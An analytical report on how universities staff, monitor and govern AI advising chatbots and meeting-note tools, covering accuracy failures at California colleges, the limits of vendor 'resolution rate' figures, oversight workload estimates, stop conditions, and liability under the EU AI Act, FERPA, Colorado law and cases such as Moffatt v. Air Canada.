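The University of Houston's chatbot, Shasta, uses a language model to write answers based on departments' websites. According to Acevedo's *Shasta Chatbot*, most of the people who first managed it worked in IT, which the university soon decided was a mistake. It created a new role in each department, the Chatbot Customer Service Manager, who reads conversations and checks the answers. IT staff can see that the software returned an answer, but they probably won't know if the registrar recently changed a rule.

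According to the University of Houston's *Shasta Chatbot*, a central IT team supports these managers with training, weekly office hours and regular transcript reviews. In planning which departments would join next, the university gave priority to those most ready to support the tool. Because Shasta draws on department websites, anyone who edits a page also changes what the chatbot tells students, even if they don't realize it.

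Rider University in New Jersey bought its chatbot, AJ, from the company CollegeVine. According to Rattigan, in *Meet AJ, Rider's new AI chatbot*, the university's head of marketing and communications is the point person and meets with the company every week. Much of AJ's information comes from interviews with staff, whom the dean of students helped choose, and AJ also uses the university's website. If AJ can't answer a question, it takes the student's details and sends them to the relevant person. Rider plans to review performance figures and correct errors about every six weeks. Six weeks is a long gap for a tool that handles registration questions, because a wrong answer could last through the whole registration period.

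Georgia State coordinated its messages to students before focusing on its chatbot's answers. According to the Hybrid Advising Co-op's playbook, a review found over 400 uncoordinated messages going to incoming students. The university then moved all texting into the chatbot, Pounce, which uses approved answers. Lindsey Fifield, who worked on the project, advises testing each message on a few hundred students before sending it to everyone, even years after launch.

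The same playbook describes how College Advising Corps, which places advisors in high schools, staffed its chatbot. It first asked existing staff to run the chatbot alongside their other work, but soon needed a full-time manager and later more staff. It advises other organizations to plan for staff in four areas: administration and technology, content and campaigns, relations with advisors, students and partners, and data. At first, the chatbot passed questions to advisors by email, and they could not see the rest of the conversation. In the chatbot's second year, the organization changed this so that questions appear in the advisor's case records with the earlier messages attached.

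Virginia Tech's *Responsible Use of AI in Advising* governs advisors' use of AI rather than a chatbot. Its "Human-in, Human-out" approach requires a person to start, guide and validate all AI-assisted work, and the advisor remains fully responsible for what the student hears. Advisors may use only approved tools, through their university accounts, and may enter student records only in tools the university has cleared for that purpose. The policy names a person to whom advisors can report worrying output. Its weakness is that it depends on careful review by people who have little time for it.

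The University of Utah's standards cover AI notes of online advising meetings. The University of Utah's *Streamlining Advising with Zoom AI Companion* sets out the steps:

1. The advisor asks for the student's explicit verbal consent.
2. The software transcribes the meeting and summarizes the topics, deadlines and decisions. The student can have it stopped at any point.
3. The advisor corrects the summary and adds what is missing.
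4. The advisor saves it as the official note of the appointment.

Other universities are more cautious. The University of Minnesota's *ZoomMate and risks of third-party AI tools* warns staff never to quote, paraphrase or form assumptions from what such tools produce, because they can miss tone and context. These errors matter in advising because the next advisor will read the saved note as fact. If the summary changes "I sometimes think about leaving" to "student plans to leave", nobody who missed the meeting can correct it. Getting a student's consent to use the tool doesn't prevent such errors, and she may find it hard to refuse an advisor whose help she needs.

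| | Who owns it | Who updates the content | Who takes handoffs | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houston's Shasta | Central IT, with the administration division as business owner | Each department, through its website | Department staff | Not stated |
| Rider's AJ | Marketing, with student affairs | Chosen staff, the website and the vendor | The relevant office | Not stated |
| Georgia State's Pounce | A central team | The central team | Offices such as financial aid and advising | Not stated |
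| Virginia Tech's rule | The advising community | The advisor, for each piece of work | None needed, since the advisor deals with the student | The advisor, by not using AI |
| Utah's meeting notes | A council that sets advising standards | The advisor, for each note | None needed | The student or the advisor |

The last column is the most worrying for the three chatbots. Each university may well have someone who can take its chatbot offline, but an advisor who spots a wrong answer late on a Friday in registration week needs to know who that is. Even the University of Houston's *AI Chatbot*, which describes the most detailed support arrangements, lists no minimum service level, so departments have no guaranteed repair time.

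### Wrong answers in California

The Markup's *California colleges spend millions on faulty AI systems* (2026) reports that when journalists tested chatbots at the state's community colleges, the chatbots usually answered common questions correctly but were less reliable on specific ones.

- East Los Angeles College's chatbot named a president who had left the post the year before, and gave the wrong hours for the financial aid office.
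- When reporters asked it in Spanish whether they needed a Social Security number to enroll, it told them to visit the registrar to update their number. In English, it started talking about financial aid.
- Fresno City College's chatbot sent people to wrong offices. A student learned about the free food pantry only when she accidentally misspelled a word in her question, and the reporters got the same result.
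- Santa Monica College's chatbot left out the campus wellness center when reporters asked about mental health counseling. It now includes the center.

The first three failures came from chatbots built on platforms from the vendor Gravyty, which Houston also uses. Los Angeles relies on a library of approved answers, which staff at its nine colleges review at least once or twice a year. If a fact changes at a random time between reviews, the chatbot gives the old answer for six months on average with yearly reviews, or three months with two reviews a year.

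Santa Monica's chatbot, which uses ChatGPT to answer from the college's website, did better on most questions. That doesn't prove generative tools are more accurate, because Santa Monica is also a single college whose staff regularly update the site. The investigation gives examples rather than an error rate, so colleges can't use it to estimate how often to expect such mistakes.

District officials blamed the chatbots' settings and sources rather than the technology. One Los Angeles official said the chatbots mainly serve the public, since enrolled students can get personal information from the campus portal. That is a reasonable defense against complaints about degree audits, but not against complaints about the president's name or the office's opening hours, which members of the public would ask for.

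Students noticed the problems before the reporters did. One computer science major gave up on the chatbot when it kept asking him questions, and he usually used Google, Reddit and the college's website instead. A college that waits for complaints would never have heard from him. Outside monitors are no quicker to find such problems. The OECD's *California Colleges' AI Chatbots Provide Inaccurate Information, Frustrating Students* (2026) lists the case in a public log of AI incidents, but it only repeats what the journalists had found.

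### Tools that institutions withdrew

The University of Illinois Chicago built a chatbot called Socrates in 2019 and later dropped it. Machajewski, who works in academic technology there, writes in *Horses, Not Replacements* (2026) that this happened because costs were high, the hand-built language rules were brittle, and the university had not developed the capacity to maintain the chatbot. He adds that the technology did not fail catastrophically, so no single error would have warned anyone.

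The Los Angeles school district shelved its chatbot, "Ed," in June 2024 because the start-up that made it had laid off more than half its staff. The district had used the chatbot for three months and spent nearly $3 million on it. According to The Markup's *California's two biggest school districts botched AI deals* (2024), a spokesperson would not discuss the chatbot's performance or how many people had used it. A college that keeps its own copy of the approved answers and conversation logs can move to another vendor if its vendor fails.

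New York City's mayor shut down the city's public chatbot in February 2026 because it gave harmful advice. Journalists had found that its guidance could lead people to break the law. Neither this chatbot nor Ed served college students, but both show who decides when an institution has no plan for shutting down a tool. For Ed it was a failing supplier, and for New York's chatbot it was the mayor.

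### Why "resolved" does not mean "correct"

Houston reports that Shasta had handled 32,034 chats by early October 2025 and resolved 82% of them. Acevedo describes a resolved chat as one in which the chatbot successfully answered the question without further assistance. *From Calls to Clicks*, a case study by Gravyty, which sells the software, repeats the figure. The software can record whether a user then asked for more help, but it cannot determine whether the answer was right.

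LearnWise, another vendor, claims a resolution rate of 98.1% in *The University of Gloucestershire optimizes student support services with AI*. It also says that the tool passed 184 of 9,756 conversations, or 1.9%, to staff. The "resolved" share is therefore every conversation that did not go to a person, whether the student got a correct answer, believed a wrong one or gave up.

Suppose a tool handles 9,000 conversations a term and resolves 82% of them, or 7,380, without passing them to staff. If 5% of the resolved conversations contain a wrong answer, 369 conversations misinform a student, but the resolution rate is still 82%. Making the link to a staff member harder to find would raise the rate without improving any answers. Reviewers should therefore sample mainly from resolved conversations, since staff will see the others anyway.

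Resolution rates are also a poor way to compare departments. Campus Technology's *From Calls to Clicks* (2026), which introduces a paper sponsored by Gravyty, gives rates of 80% for Houston's admissions office and 90% for the office that issues campus cards. The card office's rate is probably higher because questions about lost cards are easier to answer.

Call volumes are better evidence, because a student whose problem remains will often phone. Houston's departments received 3,417 calls in August 2024 and 2,807 a year later, a drop of 18%. But some students may have stopped trying, and comparing two Augusts can't separate the chatbot's effect from that of other changes. Gravyty also reports a 75% drop in live chats with IT staff. The University of Houston's *Message from UIT* announces that IT has merged live chat with Shasta, so students now reach the chatbot first. That would reduce live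 chats even if the chatbot's answers were poor.

### The hours behind 9,000 conversations

Gravyty says Shasta handled more than 9,000 conversations in its first semester, so 9,000 a term is a realistic load. The table shows the estimated work under each form of oversight, assuming that 18% of conversations go to a person, the share Shasta did not resolve.

| Oversight | Calculation | Hours a term | Hours a week, over 15 weeks |
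|---|---|---|---|
| Prior review of every draft | 9,000 × 2 minutes | 300 | 20 |
| Escalation of 18% | 1,620 × 10 minutes | 270 | 18 |
| Sampling review of 2% | 180 × 5 minutes | 15 | 1 |

If the tool can't draft a usable answer to 18% of the questions, prior review takes 516 hours, nearly a full-time job for the term, compared with 285 hours for escalation with sampling. Under prior review, advisors spend 246 hours reviewing the other 7,380 drafts and 270 hours answering the difficult questions, at ten minutes each. Escalation seems to save almost nothing only if the estimate for prior review assumes that the tool can draft a usable answer to every question.

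The extra 231 hours give staff a chance to catch wrong answers before students see them. An office can get much of that benefit in less time by choosing which questions to review in advance. If one conversation in ten concerns prerequisites or whether a course counts toward a degree, reviewing those 900 beforehand takes 30 hours.

The handoff rate affects total hours more than anything else. Each percentage point adds 90 conversations and 15 hours of work, as much as the entire sampling review. Cutting the rate from 18% to 10% saves 120 hours, which is a gain if the tool can now answer more questions. But the rate can also fall because the tool hands over fewer of the students who need staff help, so a college should not accept a lower rate as an improvement until a sample shows that the answers are at least as accurate as before.

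These hours also leave out maintenance. A full-time manager like the one at College Advising Corps works about 600 hours in a 15-week term, twice the time that escalation and sampling take together, though some of those hours go to outgoing campaigns. Maintenance time doesn't grow much with the number of conversations, so a small college with 900 conversations a term would need only about 29 hours for escalation and sampling but might need nearly as much maintenance as a large one. For a college of that size, a good search page and a staffed inbox could well be cheaper.

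Some offices use students for part of the work. California State University, San Bernardino, seeks a part-time student assistant to evaluate its chatbot, look for gaps in its content and take live chats, according to *Seasonal Chatbot*, a job listing reposted on ZipRecruiter. A student can readily notice an unclear answer but can't be expected to know whether a transfer credit counts. The university would need to give evaluators an answer key or have them send any answer about a requirement to an advisor to check.

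### What to watch after launch

Chen (2025), a lecturer at the University of Lancashire, built an assistant for business students. In *How to harness AI for student support*, Chen calls the initial build "the easy part" and regards continuous updating as essential maintenance. No single check finds every kind of error, so an office needs several checks.

| Check | How often | What it finds | What it misses |
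|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled conversations | Weekly | Confident wrong answers | Rare errors |
| Complaints from students and advisors | As they arrive | Errors that someone noticed | Errors that nobody noticed |
| Unanswered questions | Weekly | Gaps in the sources | Wrong answers |
| A fixed list of 50 questions | Weekly, and after any change to the catalog or model | Answers that have changed | Anything not on the list |
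| Results by student group | Each term | Worse service for some students | Problems that affect everyone equally |

An office that reviews 2% of 600 weekly conversations reads 12 a week, or 180 of 9,000 over a 15-week term. Suppose an outdated page gives three students a week the wrong prerequisite, or 45 over the term. The sample has about a 60% chance of including at least one of those conversations by the end of the term, and that chance reaches 50% only after about 11 weeks. Sampling risky topics more heavily improves the odds. If 1,800 of the 9,000 conversations concern requirements and deadlines, the office can draw half of its sample from those, which raises the chance to about 90% with no extra work. To estimate the overall error rate, staff have to weight each half of the sample by the number of conversations it represents.

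Advisors will be the first to hear about many errors, when a student says the chatbot told her something else. They need one place where they can report these errors in less than a minute, like the named contact at Virginia Tech.

Retesting a tool with the full set of 300 questions and two raters takes about 20 hours at two minutes an answer, so an office will probably do it only for a new catalog or a new model. A shorter weekly test uses 50 questions about facts that change, such as deadlines, office hours, prerequisites and the president's name. One person can check the answers in under two hours, or less if software shows only those that differ from last week's. The office can't use this test to estimate the error rate, but it would have caught East Los Angeles College's mistakes within a week. The contract should require the vendor to announce model changes in advance so that the office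 knows when to retest.

**Student groups.** The simplest way to check for language gaps is to ask the tool the same 50 questions in English and Spanish and compare the answers. Differences in who uses the tool may create larger gaps. UPCEA's *AI Augments, Never Replaces*, by Machajewski, warns of a two-tier system in which privileged students see advisors and others get chatbots. It recommends mapping which students get advisors and which get chatbots by income, family background and type of program. A college can do this with records it already has.

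Each entry in the incident log should record the question, the wrong answer, its source, who found it, when the error began, and how many other students got the same answer. Correcting the source web page doesn't help students who already got the wrong answer, so someone has to search the transcripts and write to them. That is possible only if the tool identifies its users. Shasta can give students their own account balances, so it must identify at least some of them, but a chatbot for anonymous visitors can't. Asking for an optional email address would help, but visitors who gave one would have somewhat less privacy.

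**Stop conditions.** The office decides before launch what will make it stop, and who gives the order:

| What happens | What staff do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| The tool misses a message about self-harm | Take it offline the same day and contact the student if possible | Any supervisor on duty |
| It gives a wrong answer that could delay a graduation | Block that topic and send those questions to advisors | The content manager |
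| Five or more of the last 48 sampled answers are wrong | Take it offline until it passes a retest | The owner of the tool |
| Nobody is available to take handoffs | Show office contacts and an emergency number in place of the chat | The advising office |

The third rule is meant to catch a collapse. If the true error rate is 3%, a sample of 48 has only about a 1% chance of containing five errors, so false alarms are rare. If the rate jumps to 15%, the rule works about 87% of the time. But a rise from 3% to 6% would trigger it only about 16% of the time, so the office also needs to compare error rates from one term to the next. (These figures assume an ordinary random sample. One that favors risky topics needs a higher limit.)

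The ability to block a single topic matters because shutting down the whole tool adds a lot of work for staff. At 600 conversations a week and ten minutes each, a shutdown could add up to 100 hours of work in the first week. A manager who can only switch the whole tool on or off therefore has a strong reason to delay acting on a problem.

### Where the saved time goes

Colleges usually say that these tools free staff for work that needs a person. At launch, Rider's dean of students told Rattigan that the university was "not hiring any less people" and wanted only to improve service, but this statement of intent doesn't show what the university will do. Chen reports that email traffic fell by 30% between August 2023 and August 2024. The person who built the assistant also helped answer the email, so the time saved probably still went to helping students.

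In BYU-Idaho's *Using AI to Make Academic Advising More Personal* (2026), advisor Amy Staiger says that using AI during appointments, with the student's permission and on a shared screen, lets her listen more. She asks the student what the tool got wrong. Students can spot errors about their own interests but not about degree requirements, so the method suits career exploration better than course planning. The article is the university's own publicity, and nobody measured the change. Utah also expects its meeting notes to free up time for students, but says it is still measuring the outcomes.

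The opposing view is that institutions will use the savings to give each advisor more students. Machajewski argues in the UPCEA article that if advisors end up with 400 students instead of 300, the college will have entrenched its problem. Each student would then get a quarter less of the advisor's time, so the tool would have to take over a quarter of the work to keep the service as it was. The Mainstay (2026) press release about a financial aid chatbot at three rural California colleges quotes a state official who welcomes the chance to "serve more students with the same resources". Serving more students may be a good use of public money, but it doesn't leave more time for each one.

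Bottom Line, a college access organization in the Hybrid Advising Co-op, offers the clearest example of a larger caseload. Its usual caseload was 300 students per advisor. In its chatbot program it is 650, and all the advisors share responsibility for all the students. An advisor with 1,000 hours a year for students would have about 1.5 hours for each, down from 3.3. That is still a gain for the students in the program, who attend colleges outside Bottom Line's network and would otherwise have had no help from it. But a college that made the same change for students who already had advisors would cut the advisor time available to each of them by more than half.

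None of these accounts documents a college laying off advisors because of an AI tool, and the savings look too small to cause many layoffs. In *Major UK University saves 0.76 FTE and resolves 1,000 daily queries*, the vendor Comm100 claims to have saved about three-quarters of one full-time job at a university where 20 to 30 people staffed live chat in each shift. Houston's 610 fewer calls in August would save about 100 hours if each took ten minutes. Divided among several departments, that is not enough to cut or create a post. Most of the saved time belongs to staff who answer phones in offices such as financial aid, so it doesn't become advising time unless the college moves money or people between offices.

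Officials in California argue instead that answering the same questions with staff around the clock would cost far more. Santa Monica pays $57,000 a year for about 4,000 conversations a month, or about $1.20 each. The district that includes Fresno pays about $290,000 a year for 5,000 a month, or about $4.80 each, though its contract also covers live chat and texting. A ten-minute call with a staff member who costs the college $30 an hour costs $5. By this rough comparison, the officials' argument holds easily for Santa Monica, but for the Fresno district it depends on how much live chat and texting are worth and how many students had to call anyway after getting a wrong answer.

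Machajewski recommends that colleges publish a commitment to use efficiency gains to give advisors more time with students or better working conditions, not to cut staff. Such a promise is hard to check unless the college records the number of advisors, their caseloads and their appointment hours before the launch, then publishes the same figures each year. If the tool handles 9,000 conversations a term and appointment hours haven't risen after two years, the time saved didn't go into appointments.

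## Who answers for wrong advice: laws, court cases and professional rules

Good records can show how a wrong answer reached a student, but laws, contracts and professional rules determine whether anyone has to put it right. Most new laws on AI regulate the decisions that institutions make about people, and wrong advice usually isn't such a decision. If a tool wrongly tells the psychology major that Statistics can wait, she chooses her own courses based on that advice, and the college hasn't refused her anything.

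### One wrong answer and five parties

In the earlier prerequisite example, the student lost a term because of an old catalog page. Suppose an advisor had approved the draft in thirty seconds. Everyone involved contributed to the mistake, and each could blame someone else and be at least partly right.

| Party | What it did | Its defense | What would test the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Sold a tool that treated an old rule as current | The college chose the documents | A log of the passage behind each answer |
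| IT office | Loaded the whole website | It doesn't know the curriculum | A list of who approved each source |
| Advising office | Set the number of drafts per advisor | Advisors could reject any draft | The time advisors had for each draft |
| Advisor | Approved the draft | The citation looked official | Whether she opened the page |
| Student | Registered without Statistics | The college had told her she could | The saved message |

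Nobody had the job of removing old catalog pages, because the department left the website to IT and IT left the content to the department. The advising office decided how many drafts each advisor had to review but did not approve any itself.

Delay widens the gap. The student who gets a wrong answer in the fall may not find out until April, when the system blocks her from registering for Research Methods. By then the advisor may have left and the office may have deleted the conversation. She can still take Statistics over the summer and graduate on time, but if she found out in September, she would graduate a term late. A college could spare her most of the harm by paying for the summer course before anyone settles who was at fault.

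### Which tools the EU AI Act treats as high-risk

The AI Act applies to institutions in the European Union, and to those elsewhere if people in the EU use the output of their tools, for example at an American university's campus in Florence. It places duties on providers, which develop a system or market it under their own name, and on deployers, which use one in their work. A university that builds and uses its own chatbot is both.

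Most of the duties concern high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists four such uses in education, and Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the current text:

- deciding access or admission, or assigning people to institutions
- evaluating learning outcomes, including when the results steer a student's learning
- assessing what level of education a person will receive or can access
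- monitoring students for prohibited behavior during tests

Annex III does not list advising as a high-risk use, so the classification depends on what a college does with a tool. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) treat a university chatbot that answers applicants' questions about admission as not high-risk, because it gives general information and doesn't influence who gets in. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that answers questions about prerequisites is not high-risk.

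A tool that recommends study paths can be high-risk or not, depending on how it is used. The Commission does not count a system that suggests courses or programs to students based on the interests and goals they provide, because it helps students decide and the institution doesn't use it. It does count a placement tool that advises educators whether a student belongs in a beginner or an advanced class. Many college tools lie between these examples. If advisors also see the recommendation, and it affects which courses they let a student take, the college would be safer assuming the tool is high-risk.

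The draft doesn't mention models that predict dropout. Its closest example is a learning analytics platform that tracks students' progress and gives teachers insights. The Commission does not consider such platforms high-risk because they generally make no final decisions about anyone's education. A risk alert that prompts an advisor to call a student fits that description. The Commission's conclusion depends on limiting "learning outcomes" to assessments that count toward a final grade or qualification. The Act's wording is broader, and a court could read it to include a score that steers what a student studies.

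A system on the Act's high-risk list can be exempted from the high-risk category if it does only a narrow or preparatory task, but never if it profiles people. Profiling is the automated evaluation of personal characteristics, and a dropout score does this. Profiling rules out the exemption but doesn't by itself put a system on the list. If a college uses a dropout score only to offer help, the model is probably not on the list. If it uses the same score to decide who may enter the nursing program, the model is on the list and can't be exempted.

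These readings could change. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But regulators will probably follow them, as the lawyers Simon, Ridgway and colleagues note in *AI Act Update* (2026). Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a vendor's blog post, reports that the Commission expects to adopt the final version by the end of the year.

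Since February 2025, the Act has also banned educational institutions from using AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Limante (2026), who works in the Commission's AI Office, explains in *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act and Its Implications for AI in Education* that the Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions from biometric data, such as a face or voice. The ban would therefore cover a tool that detects frustration in a student's voice during an online advising meeting, but not one that escalates a typed message about self-harm.

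### What the Act requires, and when

Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the EU AI Act's high-risk duties. It took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the original deadline for those duties, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives December 2, 2027 as the new deadline for the uses in Annex III.

From then on, Article 14 will require providers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias (which the article names), disregard the system's output and stop it. Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An office that gives a reviewer thirty seconds per case would struggle to show that it had complied. Deployers must also keep the system's logs for at least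 six months and tell people when such a system helps make decisions about them. According to Limante, some deployers, including public bodies, may also have to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights.

These duties match what the experiments and trials suggest overseers need, but they won't apply to most advising tools, which probably aren't high-risk. None of the duties cover the psychology major's question about Statistics.

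A lighter duty applies more widely. Under Article 50, providers must make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. The Omnibus did not postpone this duty for systems that interact directly with people, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's regulator, so it has applied since August 2, 2026. The duty covers a chatbot but probably not a tool that drafts messages for an advisor, since the student is then dealing with the advisor.

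Article 4 of the EU AI Act, as enacted in 2024, requires providers and deployers to ensure that staff who work with AI know enough about it. This duty applies to every kind of AI system, so it would cover advisors who use a drafting tool. In 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing it with a duty on governments to encourage such knowledge, so a college should check the current wording before relying on either version.

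Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The law allows exceptions, such as when the person gives explicit consent, but even then the person can usually demand human intervention and contest the result. Automatically blocking a student's registration because of a risk score is probably such a decision, but an alert that leads to a phone call is not.

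EU limits on automated decisions may still apply when a person reviews each score but always agrees with it. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A college could face the same argument if a vendor's score in practice determines who gets into a program.

### Federal money and student records in the United States

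The United States has no federal law like the AI Act. In July 2025, the Department of Education sent grantees a letter confirming that they may spend federal grant money on AI, including tools for college and career advising, if they follow existing law. According to the letter, educators should lead the use of AI and protect students' privacy. The letter doesn't set an accuracy standard or a caseload, or give students a legal claim if they get a wrong answer.

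The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) governs student records. A college may share these records with a vendor without the student's consent if the vendor does work that employees would otherwise do and the college directly controls how the vendor uses the records. The college has no such control when an advisor pastes a student's details into a personal chatbot account.

FERPA also lets students inspect their records and ask the college to correct anything inaccurate or misleading, with a hearing if it refuses. This could help a student whose AI meeting notes turned a passing doubt into a plan to leave. It doesn't help the psychology major, because her records are accurate. Students can't sue under FERPA, as the Supreme Court held in *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002), so enforcement is up to the Department of Education.

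Title VI of the Civil Rights Act forbids racial discrimination by colleges that receive federal money, but under *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), students can sue only over intentional discrimination. A college therefore takes a greater legal risk if it puts race into its risk model, as the four universities in The Markup's investigation did, than if its model leaves race out but makes more errors about Black students, though the errors may look much the same to students.

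### Colorado's second attempt

Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024, but it never took effect. The governor signed a lighter replacement on May 14, 2026, weeks before the original was due to begin, according to Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset* (2026). The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027. A legal challenge by Elon Musk's company x.AI could delay the new law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

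The law covers technology that processes personal data and materially influences a decision about someone's access to education, among other things. It excludes routine academic administration and student support that don't influence such a decision. It also excludes chatbots that provide information, if nobody intends them or sets them up for use in such decisions and an acceptable use policy forbids using their content that way. A college that wants this exclusion needs to write that policy.

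The table applies the two laws to advising. The entries are inferences, except for the examples that the Commission gives, and no court has tested them because most of the duties haven't taken effect.

| Use of the tool | EU AI Act, on the Commission's draft reading | Colorado from 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot answers a question about prerequisites | Not high-risk, but students must know it is AI | Outside, if the college has the required policy |
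| A tool drafts a reply for an advisor | Not high-risk | Outside |
| A tool suggests majors to a student based on interests she entered | Not high-risk | Outside |
| A tool advises staff on which course level a student should enter | High-risk | Probably covered |
| A risk alert prompts an advisor to call | Probably not high-risk | Probably outside |
| A risk score helps decide who enters a program | High-risk | Covered if the score affects the outcome |

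When a covered tool contributes to a bad outcome, the institution has 30 days to explain the decision and the tool's part in it. The student can ask the institution to correct wrong data and provide "meaningful human review". The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to change the decision, look at the primary evidence, know the tool's limits and not default to its output. These requirements are the most useful legal definition of oversight for an advising office, though the law will rarely apply to one.

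Colleges subject to FERPA can rely on their existing procedures for records and appeals, and the law requires human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Enforcement is weak because only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, usually after giving the institution 60 days to fix the problem, and students get no new right to sue.

California's privacy regulations on automated decisions cover education, and businesses must comply from January 2027. But the underlying act applies to for-profit businesses, so it generally doesn't cover public and nonprofit colleges.

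### A chatbot's promise in British Columbia

Since these laws mostly don't cover wrong answers, a student would have to rely on older law about careless statements. The best-known chatbot case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. According to Deeth Williams Wall's *BC Tribunal Finds Air Canada Liable for Inaccurate Advice*, the chatbot suggested that Moffatt could travel first and apply for the reduction afterward, but it linked to a page with the opposite rule. The airline refused to refund the difference.

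In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had claimed $880, according to Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability*. Mondaq's *Airline Ordered to Compensate a BC Man* puts the damages at $650.88. To succeed in such a claim, a person must show that the other side owed them a duty of care and carelessly made a false statement, and that they reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result.

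Air Canada implied that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission" (quoted in Low, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). The airline also argued that the correct rule was elsewhere on its website, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the site against another. According to Foster & Company's *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149 (CanLII)*, Air Canada also relied on its contract terms without producing them, so the tribunal dismissed that defense without deciding whether the terms would have protected the airline.

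The ruling on the chatbot's status probably applies to colleges too, because there is no obvious reason to treat a university's website differently from an airline's. The rest of the decision applies less well. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, even in British Columbia. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, presents the ruling as one about publicly available commercial websites, and the duty of care came from the relationship between a business and its customer. American courts have been reluctant to find such a duty between colleges and students. Moffatt's loss was also simply the difference between two fares, while the psychology major would have to prove that she would otherwise have graduated on time and what the delay cost her.

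### When the advisor was human

American courts have often heard cases about wrong advice from people. In *Hendricks v. Clemson University* (2003), a baseball player transferred to Clemson for his last year of college sport. An advisor gave him wrong information about the courses he needed, which made him ineligible to play. The South Carolina Supreme Court ruled for the university, holding that advisors owe students no legal duty of care and rejecting his claims that Clemson had broken a contract or a special duty of trust.

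Courts are generally wary of claims that a school taught or guided someone badly. They see no clear standard for good teaching, find it hard to determine what caused a student to fail, and don't want to run universities. These reasons make sense for advice on choosing a major, where two good advisors might disagree, but less sense for advice about prerequisites, which anyone can check against the catalog.

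The Iowa Supreme Court drew roughly this line in *Sain v. Cedar Rapids Community School District* (2001). A high school counselor had told a basketball player that an English course would count toward eligibility for college sport. It did not, and he lost a scholarship. The court let his claim of negligent misrepresentation go to trial because it concerned specific information that the counselor knew he would rely on. In *Scott v. Savers Property & Casualty* (2003), a Wisconsin student with a very similar complaint lost because the state's immunity law protected the counselor. A student at a public college may therefore lose even where the law recognizes a duty.

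Some students have asked courts for a degree instead of money. In *Healy v. Larsson*, a student at a New York community college took the courses its staff recommended, and the college refused him a degree because he lacked the right credits. A court ordered the college to award it, and the state's highest court upheld the order in 1974. But in *Olsson v. Board of Higher Education* (1980), the same high court refused to order a diploma for a student whose professor had misdescribed how the college would grade an exam. The court reasoned that a diploma certifies knowledge and that the college had already offered him another attempt at the exam.

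These two New York cases suggest a sensible internal rule. If a student can show that the college's tool misinformed her, the college can waive a purely administrative requirement, such as the order of two courses she can handle at the same time. If the requirement concerns what she has to know, the college can instead give her a free course or another attempt. The tool should let students email themselves a copy of the conversation so that they have evidence. This rule would probably help more students than lawsuits would, since few would sue over one term.

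### Contracts and disclaimers

Software contracts commonly limit a vendor's liability to about a year's fees and exclude indirect losses such as lost earnings. Suppose a college pays $57,000 a year, as Santa Monica does, and five students graduate late because of an outdated page. If each loses $15,000 in tuition and pay, the total is $75,000. Under such a contract, the college would recover $57,000 at most, and perhaps nothing. Providers of language models also tend to make customers responsible for checking the output. OpenAI's terms, for example, include a warning not to treat it as the only source of truth.

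Colorado's new law limits such contracts in cases of unlawful discrimination. When a covered tool contributes to discrimination, courts will divide fault between the developer and the institution. A contract can't make one side pay for the other's own discriminatory acts, unless the institution used the tool in a way the developer never intended and the developer met its duty to provide documentation. The law has no similar rule for wrong advice, so the college has to negotiate those terms itself.

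Colorado will require developers of covered tools to give their customers a list of known limitations, instructions for human review and notice of significant updates. A college could write the same duties into its contract for a chatbot that the law doesn't cover. It should also require a log of the passages used for each answer and help finding students who got wrong answers. In the EU, a provider that considers a system on the Annex III list exempt must document why, and a university can ask for that document before it buys.

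Colleges do the same when their chatbots tell students to "check with your advisor." This disclaimer weakens a student's claim that it was reasonable to rely on the answer, but it is unclear by how much, since Moffatt won even though the chatbot had linked to the right page. Advising offices can handle the disclaimer only because most students ignore it. If all 9,000 conversations in a term led to a ten-minute check, the checks would take advisors 1,500 hours, five times as long as reviewing every answer in advance.

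A narrower disclaimer makes more sense. On questions that could delay graduation, the tool can tell the student to confirm the answer before registering, link to the current catalog entry and offer an appointment. If one conversation in ten raises such a question and half of those students follow up, the 450 follow-ups would take 75 hours.

### Should the advisor answer for it?

Professional rules generally hold the advisor responsible, as Virginia Tech's policy does. NACADA's core values include accountability to the student, the institution and the profession. This makes sense because the advisor is the last person who can catch the error and may have information about the student that the tool lacks. A named advisor also gives the student somebody to go to. In the Colorado State simulation, participants already held mistakes against the advisor, so a rule excusing her might not protect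 her reputation. Doctors can't blame a faulty reference book for a wrong prescription either, and many advisors would like similar professional standing.

The objection to holding an advisor responsible is that she may not control the tool. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) compares the nearest human operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because the operator takes the blame when a system she could barely influence fails. An advisor is in that position if she can't remove an old catalog page, change the tool's instructions or reduce her queue of drafts.

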